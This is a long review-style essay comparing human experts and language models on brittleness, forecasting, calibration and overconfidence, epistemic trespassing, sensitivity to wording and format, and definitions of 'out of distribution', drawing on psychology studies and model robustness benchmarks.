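A drop in scores doesn't show whether an expert lacked practice at the new task or the task couldn't be learned. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but no better than chance at judging whether its shares are underpriced. The two tasks seem similar, but if the share price already reflects all public information, as Kahneman and Klein assume, no amount of practice would have helped with the second.

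A tester therefore also needs to know whether anyone, or any formula, does well on the changed task. Otherwise, the tester could too easily excuse any expert failure by calling the task unpredictable. Goldberg's simple formula shows that psychiatric diagnosis is at least partly predictable.

### What forecasting contests can show

Tetlock found that experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-term forecasting, which has become the standard example of a task with nothing to learn. Kahneman and Klein call such forecasting "simply impossible", but his result doesn't show that, because both groups might have used poor methods.

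Forecasting in general is not hopeless. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions, forecast from hours to years ahead. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were biased in some highly consequential areas. This is only weak evidence about Tetlock's questions, because forecasts can match the overall rate of events without helping much to predict which ones will happen.

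The forecasting website Metaculus compares professional forecasters with AI bots on shorter-term questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports how far a team of ten professionals has led a team of the ten best bots.

| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
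| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The seasons aren't perfectly comparable, because the 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions, on which the professionals' lead tends to be smaller, according to Metaculus. The summer 2026 result was a statistical tie (p = .935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another contest, ForecastBench, against superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records.

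A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so the questions were predictable enough for skill to matter a great deal, despite the tie. But the best people and the best bots acquired their skill in different ways and now score about the same, which makes it more plausible that many of their remaining errors come from events nobody could have foreseen. Those errors would not be evidence of brittleness in either group.

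Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. The company has a commercial interest here, but its objection is fair, because contests with only short-term questions can't show whether people or bots could forecast events many years away better than Tetlock's experts.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says researchers still need to learn how well AI forecasters do on less familiar types of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. If AI forecasters did much worse on these questions while skilled people still did well, that would be evidence of brittleness, because the people's success would show that the questions were answerable.

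## Do experts notice when they have left their area of competence?

Experts sometimes notice, but they can't rely on how sure they feel. In studies of doctors, accuracy fell much further than confidence as cases became harder. Experts seem better at noticing that a case is odd than at noticing that their own judgment has become unreliable.

### Odd cases and false confidence

Kahneman and Klein agreed on when to trust intuition, but they had different experts in mind when they considered its limits. Klein was thinking of people such as firefighters and doctors, who do the same job every day and occasionally meet an unfamiliar situation. He saw the ability to recognise that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. Some doctors, for example, sense that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness and then deliberately search for the diagnosis.

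Kahneman was thinking of professionals who use their knowledge for a purpose it doesn't suit. A psychotherapist may know a patient well and get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, but feedback on long-term predictions is late, sparse and ambiguous. The therapist has good reason to feel competent at short-term judgments, and that feeling carries over to long-term predictions.

In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and interviews, and he felt that he got to know each one and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but this didn't weaken his conviction that he understood each new candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

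These views are compatible. A doctor spots an odd case by comparing the patient with remembered patterns. To spot a bad intuition, the doctor would need to know where it came from, and people generally don't. Skilled judgments and poor guesses feel the same when they come to mind. Kahneman and Klein add that people often feel sure because their information is consistent, even when it is flimsy and repetitive. Experts are therefore probably most at risk when an unfamiliar case looks ordinary.

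According to Kahneman and Klein, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually resist requests for judgments outside their competence. People in these jobs get clear feedback and face direct consequences for mistakes. They also know who would do better. A structural engineer, for example, knows to refer a question about unfamiliar materials to a colleague who works with them. Kahneman and Klein's observation is not a measurement, but it suggests that experts can stay within their limits by knowing their colleagues' strengths, even without an inner sense of doubt.

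### Weather forecasters and doctors

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. She finds out the next day whether it rained. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites a 1977 study of weather forecasts by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler as evidence that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence.

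Doctors often don't get such feedback. In 2013 Meyer and colleagues gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder. The information arrived in stages, from the patient's history to test results, and the doctors rated their confidence from 0 to 10 as they went. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones, while their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

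The doctors noticed some of the difficulty, since they asked for more reference material on the harder cases. But they generally did not ask for more tests or consultations, according to *Bold and Wrong*, an article from CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals.

Two hard cases are a narrow basis for judging doctors in general. A case that misleads almost everyone will make almost any group look overconfident. Being hard also doesn't place a case outside an internist's field.

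Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, tried to avoid the first problem by using 60 cases that resembled ordinary practice. They asked 52 physicians in France (neurologists, emergency physicians and general practitioners) whether patients with headaches needed investigation within 24 hours. After each answer, the physicians rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

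The 52 physicians were right 78.6% of the time, and their average confidence was 87.5%. They were much less overconfident than the participants in the 2013 study, although 46 of them were still more confident than their results justified.

The physicians' confidence did contain some information about whether they were right.

| Type of case | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
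|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 89.0% | 84.2% |
| Not urgent | 87.7% | 81.7% |

These differences are statistically reliable but small. A colleague who heard "84% sure" instead of "89% sure" would probably not think to check the answer. The physicians were also more confident when they missed an urgent case than when they raised a false alarm, which is usually the less dangerous mistake.

Confidence was least informative for cases with a single warning sign, such as a stiff neck or a headache that came on suddenly. Every urgent case had at least one such sign. Median accuracy was 57.7% for cases with one sign, 86.5% for cases with none and 87.5% for cases with two or more, but average confidence did not differ reliably between the three groups.

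Lakhlifi and colleagues also report that at the end, the physicians underestimated their overall score by an average of 9.6 percentage points. But the reported median estimate, 83.3%, is higher than the physicians' actual accuracy, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which analysed calibration. Clinicians' confidence was often too high or too low for their accuracy, and they tended to be overconfident particularly about complex cases. Experience did not always improve calibration, but some studies found that experienced clinicians were better at identifying complex cases and adjusting their confidence, which supports Klein's view.

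Other studies in the review support Kahneman's. Clinicians became more confident when they received extra information, even when it had no diagnostic value. When a patient's history contained errors, both novices and experienced clinicians tended towards the wrong diagnosis while staying fairly confident. A false history can make a case look ordinary, so there is little to alert an expert.

But confidence can fall along with accuracy. In one study, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. Training can help too. When researchers asked clinicians to consider alternative diagnoses, their accuracy and calibration improved, but asking them only to reflect on their decisions did not seem to work.

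### The same people inside and outside their field

Comparing experts with novices can't show what happens when experts leave their field. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested the same people inside and outside their area of knowledge. They gave 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, 20 questions about the IT industry and 20 about the university, so each group was knowledgeable about only one half of the test.

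For each question, such as what percentage of the university's students came from San Diego, people had to give a range that they were 90% confident contained the true answer. The researchers told the students to expect about four misses in 40 questions, but both groups missed well over half. The table shows how often their ranges contained the true answer.

| Type of question | Own field | Other field |
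|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% |
| Quantities | 43% | 36% |

On the percentage questions, people recognised that they knew less outside their own field. They gave wider ranges there, which roughly made up for their larger errors, and the small drop from 44% to 41% was not statistically reliable. Their confidence fell about as much as their accuracy, but they were already far too confident within their field.

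On the quantity questions, people did worse outside their field and didn't reliably widen their ranges. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students couldn't widen their ranges enough to cover the IT industry's very large numbers. The average true answer was over 27 billion for the IT questions and about 12,000 for the university ones.

The participants knew a lot about their topics but didn't make such estimates for a living. Professionals working on their own tasks have produced mixed results. In a 2003 study of exchange-rate forecasts, the 90% ranges of both experts and novices contained the true rate only 40% to 56% of the time. In a 1982 study of auditors estimating account balances, 93% of the true values fell inside their 98% ranges, but the researchers had trained the auditors in detail on probability and let them revise their answers.

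People may also give ranges narrower than the ones they are 90% sure of, partly because narrower ranges are more useful in everyday life, according to a suggestion in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If a house sells for $525,000, for example, many people would prefer an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 over one of $200,000 to $800,000, even though only the second contains the price. If people do this, the experiments exaggerate how sure they feel. Even then, anyone who treats an expert's range as a 90% range will be wrong far too often.

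Other people also overestimate how well experts perform in their own field. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected ranges from people answering in their own field to contain the truth 75% of the time, but the actual figure was 44%. For people answering outside their field, they predicted 48%, much closer to the actual 41%. Chess experts similarly overestimated how many masters would find a shorter checkmate.

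### Knowledge that people never had or have lost

Invented terms offer a clean test of whether people recognise their own ignorance, since nobody can know what they mean. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found that people who thought they knew more about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of financial concepts that didn't exist, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance. People overclaimed in the particular subjects they thought they knew well, such as biology.

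Vanity doesn't seem to explain this. The link was just as strong when the researchers warned people that some of the concepts were fictitious, which made bluffing riskier. In another experiment, described in *Overclaiming* (Bownds, 2015), some participants took an easy geography quiz and others a difficult one. The easy quiz made people think more highly of their knowledge, and they then claimed familiarity with more places that didn't exist. Feeling knowledgeable therefore seems to cause some of the overclaiming.

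The experiments measured how expert people believed they were, so the British Psychological Society went too far in taking the research to show that experts are particularly vulnerable to overclaiming. A real expert with a modest opinion of her own knowledge might overclaim less than a confident amateur. The research still applies to experts who move into a neighbouring subject if they keep their high opinion of their own expertise.

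Experts can also lose competence without changing subject. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked people how well they could explain various topics and then had them explain those topics in full. On everyday topics, people with more education judged themselves accurately. On topics related to their college major, they overestimated their ability because they didn't realise how much detail they had forgotten.

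Graduates are not necessarily practising experts, who may forget less because they use their knowledge. But most experts studied some parts of their field once and never used them again. A specialist could feel competent in such an area and give a confident answer based on knowledge they have mostly forgotten.

### When is judging outside one's field a mistake?

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested these claims and found no such effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

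In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as an example of an epistemic trespasser, someone competent in one field who passes judgment in another where they lack competence. On his account, an expert needs enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence, and a trespasser lacks at least one of these. Ballantyne objects to outsiders holding confident opinions about a question, but not to their investigating it.

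Experts can easily miss that they are trespassing when a question belongs to several fields. Philosophers once studied free will mainly through argument and thought experiments, but neuroscientists and psychologists now study it too. A philosopher who kept working on the question in the same way could end up trespassing as the relevant evidence spread into other fields. Ballantyne praises the philosopher Al Mele for learning enough of the science to judge its bearing on free will, but says that most people on either side have not done so. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, recommend that researchers who realise they are overreaching either acquire the missing expertise or avoid confident answers.

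Ballantyne's distinction between investigating a question and being confident in the answer applies to the social and developmental psychologists who tackled a problem about memory. Their general research skills made it reasonable for them to try, but they would have been unwise to trust their conclusions over a memory researcher's.

The rule works less well where the specialists are unreliable. Ballantyne allows outsiders to dismiss astrology because astrologers' evidence and skills don't amount to a reliable method. The LessWrong post *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* objects that this convinces only people who already think astrology is worthless. Someone who thought religion or critical theory was worthless could use the same argument to dismiss it.

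A track record, where one exists, is a better basis for trust. An outsider who couldn't diagnose anyone would still have been right to trust Goldberg's simple formula for psychiatric diagnosis over the psychologists. The outsider would have needed to know how to compare predictions with results, which is a different skill from diagnosis.

In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. They add that a justified trespasser must also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer, which means taking experts' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously.

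Judging outside one's field is therefore a mistake mainly when others can answer the question more reliably and the outsider is confident despite lacking their evidence or skills. Pauling met both conditions, and he also rejected the studies that could have corrected him. People can follow Ballantyne and Dunning's advice only if they first realise they are overreaching. Since confidence is not a reliable sign of this, they would do better to ask who has a good record on this kind of question, as the engineers do.

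### Confidence in language models

The experiments above tested only people, so they can't show whether language models are better or worse than people at recognising their limits. Lakhlifi and colleagues remark that accurate confidence still seems to be a human capacity, but they didn't give their headache cases to a model. Their physicians' confidence differed by only a few points between right and wrong answers, which is a fairly low standard for a machine to meet.

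Forecasting contests allow a comparison between people and AI bots, because both state probabilities for the same questions and lose more points for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones. The best bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest tied with the professionals. If the bots had been much more overconfident than the professionals, they would probably have needed much better knowledge to do so.

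But the score combines knowledge with calibration, so the tie doesn't prove that the two teams were equally well calibrated. The tie also can't show whether the bots' confidence would fall as fast as their accuracy on less familiar questions. A tester would need to measure confidence and accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, as McKenzie and colleagues did with people.

Forecasters in such a contest give a probability even when they know little, so testing whether models decline questions they can't answer requires a different method. A tester could ask both people and models about invented terms, but would have to make up new ones because earlier ones may be in a model's training data. The test should also include real but obscure terms, because otherwise a model that answered "I don't know" every time would get a perfect score.

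## Does the wording of a problem sway people as much as it sways language models?

Wording sways people strongly when it changes what they think a question means or how hard it is to answer. Changes that carry no information, such as typing errors, seem to sway people less than language models, although the direct evidence comes from older models. Order is a partial exception because it can sway both people and models.

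Prompt sensitivity is a language model's tendency to change its answers when the wording or format of a request (the prompt) changes but its meaning doesn't. Psychologists were studying the same tendency in people long before language models existed.

### A medical test in percentages and in counts

Suppose that 1% of 40-year-old women who go for breast screening have cancer. If a woman has cancer, her mammogram has an 80% chance of being positive. If she doesn't, the chance is 9.6%. How likely is a woman with a positive mammogram to have cancer?

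When the physician David Eddy reported doctors' answers to this problem in 1982, 95 out of 100 had put the probability between 70% and 80%, according to Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. The right answer is 7.8%. It comes from Bayes' rule, which here divides the share of women who have cancer and test positive by the share of all women who test positive:

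(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 = 7.8%

Most positive results come from healthy women because they far outnumber women with cancer. Eddy thought the doctors had confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, which is 80%, with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

The same problem is easier when stated in natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single group. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

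In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined many experiments of this kind. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that, across these experiments, an average of 4% of people solved the problems with probabilities and 24% solved them with natural frequencies. The change of format made people six times as likely to succeed, but about three-quarters still failed.

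Some doctors have gained more from a change in wording. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked experienced physicians how likely a person with a positive screening test is to have colon cancer. When the information was given in percentages, their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and only one of 24 came close to the right answer of about 5%. In another group of 24, who received natural frequencies, 16 got it right.

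The gain was even larger among 160 gynaecologists, from 21% to 87%. Hoffrage and colleagues attribute it to the format, but *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* adds that the gynaecologists had learned to translate percentages into natural frequencies before the second test, so some of their improvement came from teaching.

Clinical experience does little to improve accuracy. The review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* describes two studies that found no difference between medical students and qualified doctors. In another study, 29% of newly qualified doctors estimated the probability accurately, compared with 15% of more experienced ones. Research experience did help in two studies.

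Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 hospital physicians and 56 students Bayesian diagnostic problems stated in percentages. On the four problems where people had to supply their own figure, between 80% and 93% of the physicians were wrong. Physicians also did not reliably beat students on a score that combined correctness with confidence. Specialists and senior physicians scored better than junior ones, but even their average was slightly below zero, meaning that confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones.

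The doctors failed when the problem used percentages, the usual format in clinical information, and did better with a less familiar format. Format can therefore matter a great deal to professionals, even on a question from their own work. This is not brittleness, though, because the version they failed on was the familiar one.

### Why counts are easier

The two versions state equivalent facts, but the percentages require more arithmetic because the reader first has to multiply each test rate by the share of women it applies to. In the natural frequencies, the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare the cancer is, so the reader only has to divide 8 by the sum of the two.

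Researchers disagree about what else makes counts easier. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) describe two main accounts in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that human minds evolved to learn from counting events, so giving a person percentages is like giving Roman numerals to a calculator built for Arabic ones. Their critics argue that counts help by showing which group is part of which, and that anything else that makes this clear should help too.

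The second account fits the finding that diagrams also help people. But Fenwick and colleagues point out that training improves performance in both formats too, and that a minority of people solve the percentage version without help. They cite their own unpublished work, in which mathematically trained people were highly accurate with probabilities. If that result holds up, people can learn to overcome their dependence on the format.

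Training can also hinder people. Weber and colleagues studied the errors people made with natural frequencies and found that many had converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the problem difficult again. They compare this to the Einstellung effect in Luchins' water-jug puzzles. German schools spend years teaching students to calculate with probabilities, and many teachers don't know the method based on counts.

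### Four cards

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a logic puzzle that became one of the most studied in psychology. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. An experimenter claims that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to check the claim?

The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, because the rule also allows a consonant to have an even number. According to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students got it right. Another 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone. Very few people gave a fully correct answer even when Wason warned them, with examples, not to read the rule backwards.

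In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine being police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. This time 75% chose correctly, according to the magazine Nautilus. The officer has to check the beer drinker's age and the underage person's drink, which correspond to the A and the 7.

Solving the everyday version doesn't seem to teach people the logic. According to a University of Sussex teaching handout, researchers have generally found that people do no better on the abstract puzzle afterwards, and most people don't notice that the two have the same form. This resembles the failures of far transfer in training studies.

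The bar version changes more than the wording, however. In the abstract puzzle, people have to find out whether a rule is true, whereas in the bar they accept the rule and look for someone breaking it, and they already know what underage drinkers try to get away with. The improvement therefore shows that people reason better with some content than with other content, but not that trivial rewording greatly affects their answers.

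Content affects language models as well as people, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. Hergert and colleagues found a simple example when they asked models whether a short list contained a given word. When the word was missing, the models wrongly said it was there 1.2% of the time if it belonged with the listed words and 0.8% if it came from an unrelated category.

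### Philosophers and the order of cases

Doctors may find probability hard because it is a small part of their training, but professional philosophers practise judging moral puzzles and checking those judgments for inconsistencies. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether this practice makes philosophers' judgments more stable.

In one study, philosophers, other academics and people outside universities judged pairs of moral scenarios presented in different orders. In one well-known pair, the first scenario lets someone save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person, and the second lets them do so by pushing one person into its path. The order influenced the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

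Noticing a likeness between scenarios doesn't explain the result about principles, because by then all the philosophers had read the same scenarios and only the order had differed. It might justify a change of mind between scenarios, since a person who has just condemned pushing may see a likeness to diverting the trolley that they would otherwise have missed.

In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported a follow-up in which they asked some participants to pause and think about other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were just as susceptible as the rest.

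The experiments on philosophers are the closest human parallel to prompt sensitivity, because they test experts in their own field and make a change that should not affect the answer. However, the puzzles have no agreed answers, so the experiments show that philosophers' judgments are unstable but not how often they are wrong.

### The same instructions for people and models

To compare people with models, researchers have to give both the same changes. Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues did this in 2024 with survey questions, since pollsters have long known that phrasing and the order of options can affect replies. They found that commercial models reacted to changes that made little difference to people. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, describe this study as the only earlier comparison they knew of.

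Li and colleagues moved from surveys to labelling text, a job that companies and researchers now often give to language models. People and models rated how offensive a text was on a five-label scale or chose the emotion it expressed from a list of 13. For each task, the researchers wrote a basic set of instructions and nine altered versions. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task.

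Five open models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), did the same tasks. The researchers collected 100 answers from each model for each text and version, with some randomness in word choice so that the answers could vary. They then measured how far the distribution of answers under each altered version diverged from the distribution under the basic one. A divergence of 0 means the two are identical.

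| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence from the basic version | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Answers per text and version | 10 | 100 |

People look more sensitive than language models on average, but much of this probably comes from the small number of answers. Suppose half of all people would call a text "offensive" and half "slightly offensive", whatever the instructions. Two groups of ten would split identically only about 18% of the time. The gap between the groups would have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, compared with 7 points for two sets of 100 answers. Since a divergence can't be negative, these chance gaps raise the average instead of canceling out.

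The standard deviations are more informative. People's answers diverged by about the same amount whatever the change, as would be expected if most of the divergence were due to chance. The models' answers diverged very little after some changes and a lot after others. Li and colleagues conclude that people are less brittle than models, which is reasonable, although some of the spread for models may come from differences between the five models.

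They also checked which changes affected people more than chance would explain. The table shows where they found a statistically significant shift.

| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Options in a different order | Yes | No |
| Misspelt options | No | Yes |
| Options in capital letters | No | No |
| "And" instead of "or" before the last option | No | No |
| Different options | Yes (both versions tested) | Yes |
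| Added definitions | Yes | No |
| Request for a confidence score | Yes | No |
| Request for an explanation | Not tested | No |
| Request to be careful | No | Yes |

According to the paper's abstract, typing errors and reversed options affect people less than models, but the table shows that each still shifted people's answers in one of the two tasks. The evidence is weaker for reversed options, whose effect only just passed the usual 5% threshold. With 18 comparisons, about one should pass by chance.

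The misspellings that affected people were severe. They changed the names of 12 of the 13 emotions, and "pride" became "pried", a different word. In the offensiveness task, the only misspelling was a missing "e" at the end of "offensive", and it had no detectable effect. People may therefore read past small errors but hesitate when they are unsure what an option means.

An instruction to be careful was the only change that affected people much more than it affected the models. The other changes that affected people were largely the ones that affected the models most.

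The study has several limits. The participants were members of the public, not experts. Some may have stopped reading the instructions after the first few texts, which would make people seem less sensitive than they are. The answers are also matters of opinion, so a change in them is not necessarily a mistake. The models were modest even by 2025 standards, and the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least sensitive.

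### Stronger models and damaged questions

Better models have not fully overcome this problem. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from well-known tests in ways meant to leave the right answer unchanged. They misspelt, split and merged words, added stray characters around the question, inserted irrelevant context such as emotional phrases, or had another model paraphrase it.

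The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Damaged words | Stray characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

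Claude and GPT-5 handled stray characters much better than the small Llama model did, but they still lost several points when words were damaged. These are worst cases, so the typical loss is smaller. With typing errors alone, Claude lost about two points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

Both companies have since released stronger models, and GPT-5 might have done better with its usual amount of reasoning. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude reason step by step about questions with damaged words, it became more accurate overall, but its average loss fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. In *Humanity's First Exam*, even the best recent models were less reliable when they had to answer every variant of a question correctly.

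An average score may not show how often the wording matters. Two models could each answer 100 questions in ten different wordings and be right half the time. One might get the same 50 questions right in every wording, while the other gets each question right in five wordings and wrong in the other five. Their average scores would be the same, but only the second model's results would depend on the wording.

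Romanou and colleagues capture this by dividing the variation in a model's results into two parts:

total variation = variation between questions + variation between wordings of the same question

They define brittleness as the second part's share of the total, which is 0% for the first imaginary model and 100% for the other. The share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version only once and a model can give different answers to identical questions. A high share also doesn't mean many errors, since a model that is nearly always right can have one if its few mistakes depend on the wording.

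The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how much the altered wording would affect people's accuracy. Three experts and a language model judged samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% of the judged cases kept the information needed to answer. Even with that information, people would probably also make a few more mistakes on an exam full of merged words than on a clean one.

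### Is the scoring to blame?

Some reported prompt sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 versions of the instructions for each, and compared two ways of scoring the same test.

A common way to score multiple-choice tests is to check which listed option the model rates as most probable, regardless of what it would write. Other methods search the written answer for an exact format. A model can lose the point even when its answer is correct, for example because it wrote a synonym. Hua and colleagues instead had a second language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

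The marking method made a large difference for Gemma-2, a small open model from Google. When ordinary software marked its answers to a set of school science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model marked them, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable. On mathematics problems, where the software could already recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

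Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more a product of scoring than a flaw in the models. But substantial sensitivity remained in their own check, in which human markers read answers to 50 questions from each set. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some of the 12 versions of the instructions and wrong under others. On a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. A model's average can therefore stay steady while its answers to particular questions change.

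The objection doesn't apply to every study. Li and colleagues discarded answers without a recognisable label and kept asking until they had 100 valid ones, so badly formatted answers can't explain why the models chose different labels. They may explain some of the losses in Brittlebench, where models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter.

The two sets of results are mostly compatible. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions and left the questions intact, while the commercial models in Brittlebench lost the most when the words themselves were damaged. Paraphrasing alone lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by little more than a point at most, with GPT-5 the exception.

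### Changes that a careful reader should notice

Some changes of wording ought to change the answer. A text that is "slightly offensive" on one scale may not be "mild" on another, and a definition can require annotators to count something they would otherwise have ignored. An annotator who never reacted to such changes would be disregarding the instructions. But capital letters and stray spaces give annotators no reason to answer differently.

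Li and colleagues made a similar distinction before they collected any data. They expected people to be affected by new options, definitions and extra requests, but not by reordering, misspelling, capitals or a change of conjunction. The first group of changes affected people in six of ten comparisons, and the second in two of eight.

The models also reacted most to new options. People and models generally gave more similar answers when they received the same instructions than when the instructions differed, especially with added definitions or a seven-point scale. Some of the models' sensitivity therefore matches how people respond to a real difference in meaning, and counting it as brittleness would be wrong.

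Studies that mix changes in wording with more substantive changes can make models look worse than they are. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) report that small choices shifted models' labels for business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points. But those choices included which model to use and how to describe the quality to look for. Two human assistants given different descriptions would probably disagree too.

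People and models differ most clearly in how they respond to surface changes in the text. Capital letters had no detectable effect on people in either of Li and colleagues' tasks, though with ten people per text the study could have missed a small effect. Capitals and typing errors in the options measurably shifted the models' answers.

The order of a list or a set of cases is harder to classify. Survey respondents may take the first option as a hint about what is normal, but the order of two moral scenarios gave philosophers no new facts and still influenced them. The human order effects described here all concern matters of judgment, such as whether an act is wrong or a remark offensive. Models also show order effects on questions with one clear answer. Hergert and colleagues found them even when the question was a few lines of code that would give the same result for any order of the list.

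## What counts as out of distribution for a person?

For a person, the most useful definition of "out of distribution" is a case that breaks a regularity they have learned to rely on, though other definitions suit some comparisons better. The term needs defining because nobody can list everything a person has seen, heard and read, whereas a developer can in principle list everything in a model's training set. "Unfamiliar" may therefore mean different things for people and models. For example, if typing errors affect models more than people, the difference could partly depend on how much misspelt text each has been exposed to.

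### Counting a lifetime

Even a rough count of a person's experience depends on arbitrary choices. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, estimated how many images children have seen by counting fixations, the brief pauses when the eyes rest on one spot. By the age of 13 to 15, a person has made about 779 million. But a child who stares at a wall for a minute makes about 150 fixations without seeing 150 different images, so the researchers also tried counting one image per second, one every eight seconds and one per minute. At one per minute, the total for the same age group is only about four or five million.

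The image-recognition networks in the same study were trained on 1.3 million to 3.6 billion images, and their developers knew which ones. Companies now often keep their training data secret, but they still have a record of it.

Without such a list, a case could count as "out of distribution" under at least four definitions: the person has never met it, it is rare in their experience, it breaks a pattern that has always held in their experience, or it measurably lowers their performance.

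### Never met before

The strictest definition counts any exact problem a person hasn't seen before as out of distribution, which covers far too much. Most people have never added 4,817 and 2,936, but anyone who learned addition at school can do it.

It is too broad for machines as well. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, counted a new case as familiar if it fell inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents that encloses every example. If the data are only people's heights and weights, most new people will fall inside. But every extra measurement is another way to fall outside. For data spread evenly through a ball, keeping new cases inside takes roughly this many examples, where *d* is the number of measurements:

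examples needed ≈ 2^(*d*/2) ÷ *d*

A grey image of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 measurements. A training set would need about 11 trillion such images for a new one to be likely to fall inside its convex hull. Real photographs have many more pixels, so practically every new photograph falls outside. Networks still recognise new photographs very well, so being outside the hull doesn't predict failure.

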